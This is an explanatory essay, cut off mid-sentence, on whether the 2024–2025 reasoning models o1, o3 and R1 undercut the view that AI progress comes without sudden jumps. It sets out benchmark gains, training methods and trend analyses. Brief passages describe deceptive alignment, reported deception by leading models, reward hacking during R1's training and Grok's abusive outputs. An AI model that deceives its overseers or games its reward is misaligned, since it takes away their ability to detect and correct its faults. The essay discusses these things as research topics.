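# Reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 as a test of the no-sudden-jumps assumption

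## What does the no-sudden-jumps assumption claim?

The no-sudden-jumps assumption is that artificial intelligence will affect the world gradually, so people will learn from small, visible failures how to prevent large ones. Much AI policy depends on it. A government that trusts the assumption can wait for failures, study them and then write rules, while one that doubts it has to act earlier, on less evidence, and will sometimes restrict things that would have done no harm. The practical question is whether people can still learn from mistakes in time if AI improves in leaps.

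Reasoning models gave researchers a chance to test the assumption. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. In this training, successful attempts are rewarded so that the model produces more like them. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and the full version that December. Later that month it announced a successor, o3, which it released in April 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and run, in January 2025. Scores on hard tests rose within months, and some observers saw this as the kind of leap that believers in gradual change had ruled out. Whether those believers had ruled it out depends on which version of the assumption they held.

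### The normal-technology view

The best-known case for gradual change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the label allows for enormous change. They expect that change to take decades and to stay under human control. They present this as the median outcome but don't give probabilities.

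Their argument follows a causal chain with four stages. Invention means developing new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation means developing products that use those methods. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads. In slides for a World Bank conference, which share the essay's title, Narayanan gave an example of each stage: language models, an AI code editor, individuals who create simple apps with AI, and a society that has adapted to extreme personalisation.

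Each stage has its own limits on speed. Invention needs computing power and money, and it slows when researchers crowd around one fashionable idea, as they did during the decades when most of them neglected neural networks. Innovation is slower where mistakes have serious consequences, because developers have to learn from real use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed every human chess player after a few hours of games against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice, but this took more than twenty years because safety limited how many cars a company could put on the road at each step. Adoption depends on people changing their working habits, and diffusion can require firms to reorganise and legislators to change the law.

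Factory electrification is the essay's main historical example, which Narayanan and Kapoor take from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they redesigned the whole layout of the factory around the production line, which in turn required different training, different hiring and more autonomy for workers. Firms in many industries had to discover these changes by experiment, because nobody could have worked them all out in a laboratory.

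The analogy is weak in one respect, because a generating station takes years to build, whereas a software company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, accept this and think it has probably made diffusion slightly faster. But they insist that having access to a tool is different from using it, and say that only use changes anything.

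Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* (2025) explains in its summary of the essay that later stages depend on earlier ones, but developers can only improve the earlier stages with what they learn from the later ones. For example, a group of Waymo's driverless taxis gathered in a car park at night and honked at one another, disturbing people in the flats next door. Developers discover this kind of fault by putting cars on real streets, and this one harmed nobody. On the normal-technology view, developers should discover most AI faults in roughly this way.

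### Three claims under one name

People who expect no sudden jumps may be making any of three claims. The capability claim is that AI systems' abilities will not leap far ahead of their past trend. Researchers call such a leap a discontinuity and measure its size as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the old rate. The impact claim is that effects on the world will be gradual even if capabilities leap. The feedback claim is that failures will grow gradually and visibly enough for people to correct course.

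Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on the capability claim, and they say it would hold however much progress in AI methods sped up. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call sudden improvements in methods "certainly possible" but add that these do not translate directly into economic effects, because people still have to build applications and others have to adopt them. The essay gained readers after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, and Narayanan and Kapoor responded by repeating the point. They wrote that anyone won over by the disappointment had probably misunderstood the thesis, and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to abandon it.

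They still lean towards smooth progress, and so loosely believe the capability claim, although their conclusion about economic effects does not depend on it. The essay gives reasons why methods might advance slowly, and it forecasts a gradual increase in the automation of AI research rather than a single moment of take-off. In the magazine debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan, 2025), Narayanan told Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, that he thought progress would be "continuous by default". He has since added a condition in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), where he called the framework correct "unless and until" some future discontinuity, such as one caused by AI systems improving themselves.

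The impact claim is central to the essay. Narayanan told Cotra that the effect on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside AI companies. That position had changed little by November 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expected human and organisational change to limit the pace more than capabilities do.

The feedback claim is easier to miss because the essay spreads it over several passages about accidents, misuse and control. It became explicit when Cotra asked Narayanan whether there would be a clear warning sign before it was too late if he were wrong to expect defenders to keep up with attackers. Narayanan agreed that he was assuming so, and said that if no warning came, the most likely reason would be that people had not done enough of the right measurement.

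In this claim, institutional learning means that firms, regulators, courts and professions notice a failure, understand it and change their rules or practice. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that could prompt a serious response. The Flash Crash of 2010, which the Knight First Amendment Institute essay mentions in passing, is a fair analogy for both, although it predates modern AI. US share prices plunged within minutes, probably in part because of automated high-frequency trading. New curbs on trading followed, including circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far.

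The impact claim can be true while the feedback claim is false. Social media spread over years, which gave governments time to respond, but Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that regulators have been slow to act, partly because the harms are hard to attribute. After a car crash, investigators can usually trace the harm to a faulty product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still disagree about how recommendation algorithms affect users. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some AI applications to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. In the second group, slow diffusion gives regulators time but no clear failure to learn from.

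### Why small failures should come first

Narayanan and Kapoor expect early feedback because of how organisations hand over responsibility. Their essay makes this argument in reply to a famous thought experiment, in which someone gives an AI the goal of making paperclips and the AI pursues it so literally that it seizes the world's resources. They ask how such a system would have reached a position of power. They argue that a system has to perform reliably in less critical work before an organisation lets it make consequential decisions, and that one that interprets commands too literally would fail at that earlier stage. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

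The argument has three steps: organisations first give a system low-stakes work, a dangerous flaw appears in that work, and the people in charge notice it and respond before they extend the system's powers. If all three happen, dangerous flaws are found while they can do little harm, and nobody needs to foresee them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the first step as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology, and think markets reinforce it. Their evidence is the self-driving industry, where Waymo was cautious and now leads, while Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and sold its self-driving unit. Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and was about to close when they wrote.

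Four companies in one closely watched industry (the fourth is Tesla) are a small sample. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, also disputes the first step. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most careful adopters when the least careful ones set the pace. Its example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. After an update in July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, and after it returned, millions of users went on asking it factual questions. One can read the episode as support for either side. It was a visible failure at fairly low stakes, as the feedback claim predicts, but neither the company nor its users seem to have trusted the system much less afterwards.

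The second step also has a difficulty, which an example in the essay illustrates. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of the inputs during development had been whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly relying on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals adopt complex models slowly, but it also shows a faulty system passing its early, low-stakes test and reaching patients before people found the fault.

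Deception would be a harder version of the same problem. Researchers use the term deceptive alignment for a system that behaves well during testing and early use, then turns harmful once it has enough power. Good conduct in minor tasks would reveal nothing about such a system. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay concedes that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. It treats this as an important engineering problem that developers can work on throughout deployment, since they can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to help detect deception. That may be right, but then the safety comes from the inspection, with little contribution from the low-stakes work.

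### The worry about a leap between two rounds

The opposing worry is that AI may advance too far while institutions are still learning. One round of learning is the time from a failure to a changed rule or practice. If a capability doubles every *d* months and a round lasts *T* months, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) during the round. With a two-year round and a doubling time of one year, it grows fourfold, and lessons from the last failure may well still apply. With a doubling time of four months, it grows sixty-four-fold. These figures are only an illustration, since capability has no natural unit, but they show how rapid growth, like a sudden jump, could take a system from harmless errors to very serious ones before anyone had finished responding to the harmless ones.

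Both curves in that example are smooth. The members of the AI Futures Project say their own forecast also contains no discontinuities, only growth that becomes extremely steep, and they compare it to Mount Everest, whose slopes are steep but continuous. For the feedback claim, then, the smoothness of the trend matters less than its speed relative to institutions.

Cotra adds a reason why the outside world might miss the small failures. She fears that companies will apply AI mainly to their own research and put only modest effort into products, so that much of the progress happens inside the companies. When they do turn to outside uses, the systems could be far more capable than anything the public has seen before. She would prefer a world in which AI needs vast amounts of real-world data for every job, because harms would then appear first in smaller forms and people would have many chances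 to respond. Narayanan thinks the scenario she fears is unlikely because, in his view, much of the learning has to happen through deployment. He also said that he would substantially change his views if there were evidence of AI companies rapidly giving their own systems broad authority.

When pressed on why progress should be continuous enough to give warning, Narayanan offered two reasons besides his default expectation. He said that good research and measurement can make it continuous, and that without continuity policy is in a very bad place, because people could justify almost any costly precaution, much as they might prepare for aliens who could land tomorrow. The second reason explains why we should hope for warning but isn't evidence that it will come. The first makes the feedback claim conditional, since people will get warning if they do the research and measurement needed for it.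 Cotra tested this with a hypothetical trial in which researchers discover, on their first attempt, that AI can already guide schoolchildren through making smallpox. Narayanan replied that testing should show well beforehand that AI was approaching that point. If it didn't, and if a pause would really keep the capability from attackers, he could see some form of pause being justified.

Misuse is the hardest case for the low-stakes-first argument. As Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in May 2026 in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to adopt AI.

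### Which evidence can test which claim

Because the three claims are separate, a result that refutes one of them can leave the others standing.

| Claim | Evidence that can test it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Test scores and the length of tasks that AI systems complete, set against the earlier trend | Several years of expected progress within a few months, across many kinds of task |
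| Impact | Reliability in real tasks, hours of use, changes in how firms work | Rapid and heavy use in consequential work soon after a leap in capability |
| Feedback | Incident records, and the time institutions take to change rules or practice after a failure | A grave failure with no smaller forerunner, or small failures that recur without correction |

The scores of o1, o3 and R1 therefore bear directly on the capability claim, which Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on. Although reliability is a property of the systems, like capability, it belongs with the evidence on impact in the table because it affects how soon a careful organisation will trust them.

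A single grave failure with no smaller precursor would count strongly against the feedback claim, but a long run of small failures would do little to support it, because people who expect a sudden jump also expect small failures beforehand. The two camps made a similar point in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where Narayanan and Kapoor compared forecasts with three authors of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Their predictions for the next few years largely overlapped. All five expected AI to behave broadly like a normal technology until it could match top human experts at virtually everything, and the three *AI 2027* authors also expected progress up to that point to be continuous.

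## How did o1 and o3 raise benchmark scores, and by how much?

The scores rose mainly because AI companies changed how they trained their models. Before 2024 they had concentrated on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. They improved their models by making them larger and training them on more text. To make a reasoning model, a company takes a pretrained model and trains it extensively on problems whose answers a computer can check.

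OpenAI has published few details of how it trained o1 and o3. DeepSeek described its method for R1 at length, so its account is the best guide to how such models work, although OpenAI's method may differ.

### Practice on problems with known answers

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, from DeepSeek's pretrained model V3. They gave the model problems in mathematics, programming and logic and told it to write out its reasoning before its answer. The model made sixteen attempts at each problem, and a simple program scored every attempt. The program compared final answers in mathematics with the known ones and ran the model's code on test cases in programming. An attempt also earned credit for putting the reasoning and the answer in their proper places.

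The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the rest of its group. If an attempt earned a reward *r*, and the sixteen rewards had a mean *m* and a standard deviation *s*, its relative score was

*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

The algorithm adjusted the model to make attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely, while limiting how much the model could change at each step. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If four of the sixteen attempts succeed, each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one succeeds, it scores about 3.9, so the algorithm reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all sixteen fail, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a pretrained model that already solves some of the problems some of the time.

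The scoring program ignored the intermediate steps, so nobody was teaching R1-Zero how to reason. Its answers still grew steadily longer during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. In one attempt it stopped partway through some algebra, wrote "wait" several times and started again from the original equation.

Guo and colleagues tracked its progress on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for the strongest American high-school students. Accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Some of that rise came abruptly at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length of an attempt to about 65,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

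R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, Guo and colleagues first trained the model on thousands of readable examples. They then alternated reinforcement learning with further training on examples, which now included ordinary writing. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, barely above R1-Zero, so reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers accounted for nearly all of the gain in mathematics.

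This practice was also cheap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites an estimate of about $1 million for R1's reinforcement learning, while leading companies often spent tens of millions of dollars pretraining one model. Companies could therefore quickly multiply their spending on reinforcement learning, which probably helps explain why OpenAI announced o3 only three months after it released the preview of o1. When OpenAI released o3, it reported that it had increased both the computation for reinforcement learning and the computation the model used to reason about its answers by about tenfold (OpenAI, 2025).

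### Paying for better answers

A reasoning model also becomes more accurate when it uses more computation to answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, charts the model's accuracy on the AIME against training computation and, separately, against answer-time computation. Accuracy rises smoothly in both charts, but the computation is on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy requires several times as much computation as the one before.

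A model can use more computation at answer time by writing a longer chain of reasoning, or by attempting the problem many times and then choosing an answer. On the AIME, o1 averaged 74% with a single attempt. It reached 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring function chose among 1,000. Voting raised the score of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model before o1, only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Voting helps little when a model is nearly always wrong, so o1 needed its training before voting could add much.

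Better training can also replace some of the repetition. OpenAI entered a specialised version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the model scored 213 points under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, which put it in the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions per problem it would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems, and it scored 396 with only 50 submissions per problem.

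OpenAI's engineers designed an elaborate procedure for the specialised version of o1 to sort and choose among candidate programs. o3 had no such procedure, but it learned during training to write a slow, simple program and check its faster program's answers against it. o3 still needed a lot of computation, because OpenAI drew about 1,000 solutions per problem from it and submitted the 50 on which it had reasoned longest.

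### Why mathematics and programming gained most

Training R1-Zero required scoring more than five million attempts. That is practical only if scoring takes almost no time or effort, as when a program can compare two numbers or run some code. Epoch AI contrasts this with a robot arm, which may need several minutes for one attempt at loading a dishwasher, and with video editing, where a person has to judge whether each edit is good.

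Guo and colleagues ran into this limit with prose. They could not write a reliable program to score it, so they had another AI model give the marks. If this training went on too long, R1 could find ways to earn high marks without writing better answers, which researchers call reward hacking, so they kept it to the last 400 steps. Software engineering was difficult for another reason: a computer can test a repair to a large program, but each test takes a long time. Guo and colleagues therefore did little reinforcement learning on such work, and R1 was only slightly better at it than V3.

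OpenAI's results in science were uneven too. GPQA Diamond is a set of multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology that experts with doctorates wrote to test people at their own level. Between GPT-4o and o1, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics and from 40.2% to 64.7% in chemistry, but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. One plausible reason is that physics questions involve more calculation, where a long chain of steps helps, while biology questions depend more on knowing the facts.

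### The scores before and after

Codeforces is a programming-contest website that rates competitors much as chess federations rate players. ARC-AGI consists of abstract puzzles that are easy for most people but had been very hard for language models. A FrontierMath problem typically takes a specialist mathematician several hours, sometimes days.

| Test | GPT-4o (May 2024) | o1 (September 2024) | o3 as announced (December 2024) | o3 as released (April 2025) |
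|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% | 96.7% | 92% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 77.3% | 87.7% | 83.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,673 | 2,724 | 2,706 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | 21% (preview version) | 75.7% at $26 a puzzle; 87.5% at $4,560 a puzzle | 41% to 53%, depending on settings |
| FrontierMath | about 2% at most | about 2% at most | about 25% | about 10% |

OpenAI published the GPT-4o and o1 scores on the first three tests in its September 2024 post. The post's text gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12%, but its table gives 9.3%. The Codeforces rating of 2,724 belongs to an early version of o3. OpenAI presented many of o3's other scores in a livestream or in charts, and secondary pages record the numbers. CometAPI's *OpenAI Unveils o3 and o4-mini* (2025) gives the 96.7% and 87.7% scores, although it attributes them to the April release. For the released model, the AIME score comes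 from the aggregator AI Stats, the GPQA score from the technology site Beebom and the Codeforces rating from the newsletter 42neurons.

The difference between the announced o3 and the released one hardly matters on the first three tests. The two 2024 AIME papers had 30 questions in total, so the drop from 96.7% to 92% is between one and two questions. The Codeforces result is especially hard to dismiss because OpenAI used contests held after the models' training data ended and searched that data for copies of the problems. GPT-4o did better than 11% of human competitors, o1 better than 89%, and o3 better than 99.8%.

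Epoch AI independently ran GPQA on models from several developers, and its results closely matched most of the scores the developers had reported. OpenAI recruited experts with doctorates to take the test, and o1 was the first model to beat them. OpenAI said this meant only that o1 was better than they were at some of the problems a person with a doctorate should be able to solve.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in open-source software, came later. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, the preview of o1 gained 8.1 percentage points over GPT-4o, the full o1 gained another 8.6, and o3 gained a further 22.8. Beebom gives the released o3's score as 69.1%. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks because they would not run on its computers.

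### What ARC-AGI cost

o3's ARC-AGI result did the most to persuade people that AI capabilities had jumped. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the test, checked the scores itself. Its report *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) calls o3 "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". OpenAI's models had taken four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. The preview of o1 then scored 21%, according to Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), and three months later o3 scored 75.7%.

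o3 made six attempts at each puzzle to reach that score. To reach 87.5%, twelve percentage points higher, it made 1,024 attempts per puzzle and used about 172 times as much computation. The foundation's figures imply that an attempt averaged about 56,000 tokens in both cases, so the additional computation went into more attempts rather than longer reasoning.

OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so the foundation had to estimate one, and it has changed its estimate several times. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded an original figure of $6,677 for 400 puzzles, or about $17 each, at the cheaper setting. The first estimate for the expensive setting was about $3,000 a puzzle. In 2025 the foundation raised this to perhaps $30,000, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. The figures in the table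 use the later price of a related model, o3-pro. Even at the cheaper setting, o3 cost more than the roughly $5 a puzzle that the foundation had paid people.

OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI's public training set. This broke no rule, because those puzzles exist for training, but ARC Prize had no untrained version for comparison and could not tell how much the training had helped. ARC Prize also noted that a combination of low-compute programs from its public competition could already score 81% on another private set of puzzles. Specialised software could therefore already do well on the test, but now a general-purpose language model could too.

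The o3 that customers got in April 2025 was a different model. OpenAI had adjusted it for chat, had given it less computation for each answer, and had not trained it directly on the puzzles. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium setting. At the high setting, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize did not count that result because the model tended to return answers to the easier puzzles first.

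The score OpenAI announced in December considerably overstated what the public would soon be able to use. The jump was still very large, since 53% is ten times GPT-4o's score and came less than a year after GPT-4o's release.

On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version released in March 2025, o3 scored under 3%. A percentage score changes fastest when a model's ability passes through the range of difficulty that a test covers, so the sharp rise on the first version and the near-zero score on the second can both accurately describe o3.

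### Who had seen the FrontierMath problems

When OpenAI announced o3, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the model could score over 25% on FrontierMath when it used a lot of computation to answer. Epoch AI had created the test and released it a month earlier, when no model scored above about 2%. After OpenAI released o3 in April, Epoch AI tested the public model and measured about 10%. It suggested that OpenAI's score might have been higher because OpenAI used more computation, better supporting software or different problems. Epoch AI used 290 problems from a later edition of the test, whereas OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180.

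Meanwhile, a dispute had begun over OpenAI's access to the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them and had access to their solutions. Epoch AI was still preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's role. Epoch AI's agreement with OpenAI barred it from disclosing that role publicly without permission, but not from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more systematic and open with them.

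The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports a verbal agreement between the two organisations that OpenAI would not train on the problems. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but the retest can't rule it out because it used the same commissioned benchmark. The 25% is therefore the least reliable number in the table. The released model's 10% better reflects what users received, and it was still about five times the previous best.

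Separately, both numbers may be too low because of errors in the benchmark, since a model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the official answer is wrong. In June 2026 Epoch AI finished an audit that found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores rose across the board after the corrections.

### Tests that barely moved

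Almost a year after o1 appeared, Epoch AI compared reasoning models with similar models that lacked the new training, on every test in its collection. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the tests, and a gain of more than five percentage points on most of the others. Scores barely improved on GeoBench, in which a model guesses the latitude and longitude where a photograph was taken, or on Lech Mazur's Writing, in which a model tries to write coherent and engaging short fiction.

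Ease of checking explains some of this, since a computer can't easily mark a story. Image interpretation may also matter more than reasoning on GeoBench. But neither explanation fits every benchmark. Reasoning models improved on VPCT, which also uses images. Several of them also beat GPT-4.5, a larger model with a reputation for good writing, on AidanBench, which asks for creative answers to open questions. Epoch AI thinks both explanations are roughly right but wouldn't rely on them to predict the result of any particular test.

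When OpenAI had people compare anonymous answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview, they strongly preferred o1-preview for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some tasks that mainly involved language.

The finding that 90% of tests improved probably overstates how broad the gains were. Researchers like to build tests from questions with definite answers because those answers are easy to mark, and the new training works best on such questions. A set of tests that reflected what people do all day would include far more tasks that can't be marked automatically.

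### The same tests in late 2026

All of these scores are now far out of date, and OpenAI has withdrawn o3 from ChatGPT. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set of the corrected FrontierMath and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest set, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name had reached 98% on Tier 4 by September.

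Test-makers have had to keep replacing their tests. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published on 52 tests. At least one model had reached 80% on 27 of them, and 23 of the remaining 25 dated from 2024 or 2025. They caution that it is generally not known how much of such progress comes from greater ability and how much from test questions leaking into training data.

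Scores still depend on test conditions as much as they did for o3. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later generation of the puzzles, when running in OpenAI's own supporting software. With the standard software that ARC Prize uses for every company's models, it scored 62.7%, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Epoch AI has turned to problems with no known solutions, so no answers can leak. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a set of 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026, which AI systems must prove or disprove within a fixed budget.

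## Do the trend data show a sudden jump?

The trend data show clearly faster progress from 2024 onwards, and probably a modest jump at the start. The jump was equivalent to between 8 and 18 months of progress at the earlier rate, which is too small to count as a discontinuity by the usual definition. The faster pace has mattered more, because the lead over the old trend grows every year that pace continues. Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming.

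### Counting a jump in years

The usual definition of a discontinuity comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a historical survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. The size of a discontinuity is how many years ahead of the past trend the progress came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The old trend would have needed 100 years to add those 200 units, but only five have passed, so the invention is a discontinuity of 95 years.

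AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it is worth at least 100. A discontinuity is robust if the earlier trend was regular enough for the new point to fall clearly outside it.

AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends and found a discontinuity of ten or more years of progress in 20 of them. Only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust. The first transatlantic telegraph cable put the speed of short messages 2,085 years ahead of its trend, and nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead. AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that looked likely to contain discontinuities, so they are rarer among technologies in general.

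Two of the trends came from AI, and neither contained a ten-year discontinuity. One was the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. The other was image recognition, where a neural network called AlexNet won a contest in 2012 and set off the modern boom in AI. AlexNet's error rate was far lower than its rivals', but the contest was only two years old and scores had already been improving quickly. A definition of discontinuity that excludes AlexNet will also exclude many other developments that surprised people at the time.

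The result also depends on which curve a researcher fits to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they were following a hyperbola, which steepens faster than an exponential.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* adds two rules that matter for AI. If a technology stalls and then makes up all the missed progress at once, that doesn't count as a discontinuity. If a faster pace persists, the researchers start a new trend at the third point and measure later progress against it.

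The second rule separates two kinds of change. A level shift is a one-off step up in a trend, and a slope change is a lasting change in how fast it rises. If the old trend rose by *b* a year, and a technology jumps by *J* and then improves *k* times as fast as before, its lead over the old trend after *t* years is

lead in years = *J*/*b* + (*k* − 1)*t*

If the pace of progress doubles, after ten years it will be ten years ahead of the old trend without any sudden jump. AI Impacts would probably record no discontinuity along the way, since each new point would be close to the new trend.

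Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance. In 1987, a new compound raised the highest temperature at which any known material could do this by an amount that would have taken 140 years at the earlier rate of progress. The rate then rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year.

### The same gain on different scales

Before anyone can draw an old trend, they have to choose a scale for it, and percentage points are a poor choice. In its text introducing o1, OpenAI reported that accuracy on the AIME had risen from 12% with GPT-4o to 74%, a gain of 62 points. On FrontierMath, o3's announced score of 25% was only 23 points above the previous best of about 2%. The first gain looks much larger, but the two are nearly equal in log-odds. The log-odds of a success rate *p* are

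ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

and they rose by about 3.0 on the AIME and 2.8 on FrontierMath. Neither figure is exact. The 9.3% in OpenAI's own table would make the AIME gain 3.3, and the 10% that Epoch AI measured for the public o3 would cut the FrontierMath gain to 1.7.

Log-odds are useful because of a simple model of testing. The model assigns each AI system an ability *θ*, and each question a difficulty *b* and a number *a* for how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. The log-odds of a right answer are then *a*(*θ* − *b*). A given rise in ability therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds whether the question is easy or hard. In percentage points, it adds a lot when the chance of a right answer is near 50% and almost nothing when that chance is near 0% or 100%. Researchers can use the model to combine many tests into one index and compare systems released years apart, even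 if no single test suits them all.

Researchers still have some choice of units. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if someone's chance of outscoring you on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, their mathematical ability has not necessarily grown by the same amount each time, even though the two steps are equal in log-odds. Converting gains into years makes different tests easier to compare, but researchers must still decide on which scale the old trend was a straight line.

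### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most direct test of whether progress sped up. It uses four measures. The first, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines scores from many benchmarks. The second is an index that combines several mathematics tests, including FrontierMath. The third is the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time. The fourth is an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems.

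Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line, meaning a constant pace. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, which allows both a level shift and a slope change. A third was a line that could bend once, at the date that best fit the data. The other five accelerated smoothly, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

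A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early models, compared the curve's predictions with the models released over the following months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over six months. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, such as counting only record-setting models or only the main releases of three large companies, and its broad conclusions held for all four.

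On three of the measures, a single straight line from 2023 onwards predicted worse than curves that allowed progress to speed up. Using one line for reasoning models and another for other models worked best overall. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance, and their line then rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models.

This is strong evidence of acceleration but weaker evidence of a jump. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves, which contain no jump, also predicted well on individual measures. To judge how close the curves were in performance, Epoch AI dropped one observation or a short block of data at a time and checked whether a different curve would then have predicted best. It describes this technique as approximate and says it can't determine a precise growth rate.

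The split between reasoning models and others also does not isolate one cause, because over the same few months companies began using much more reinforcement learning, their models began writing out reasoning, and users began paying for more computation per answer.

A single straight line fit the WeirdML data best. Models have five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies had not designed their new training for such restricted conditions. The index also covers only about a year before reasoning models, so a real change of pace could easily have gone unnoticed.

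The three measures that did accelerate overlap heavily, because all of them draw mainly on programming and mathematics, the subjects that suit reinforcement learning best. The post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that the acceleration in ECI and in the time horizon may come from a shared measurement flaw, since people choose and build benchmarks partly in response to what current models can do. The agreement among the three measures is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

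### The length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids percentage scores by asking how long a task would take a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the predicted chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

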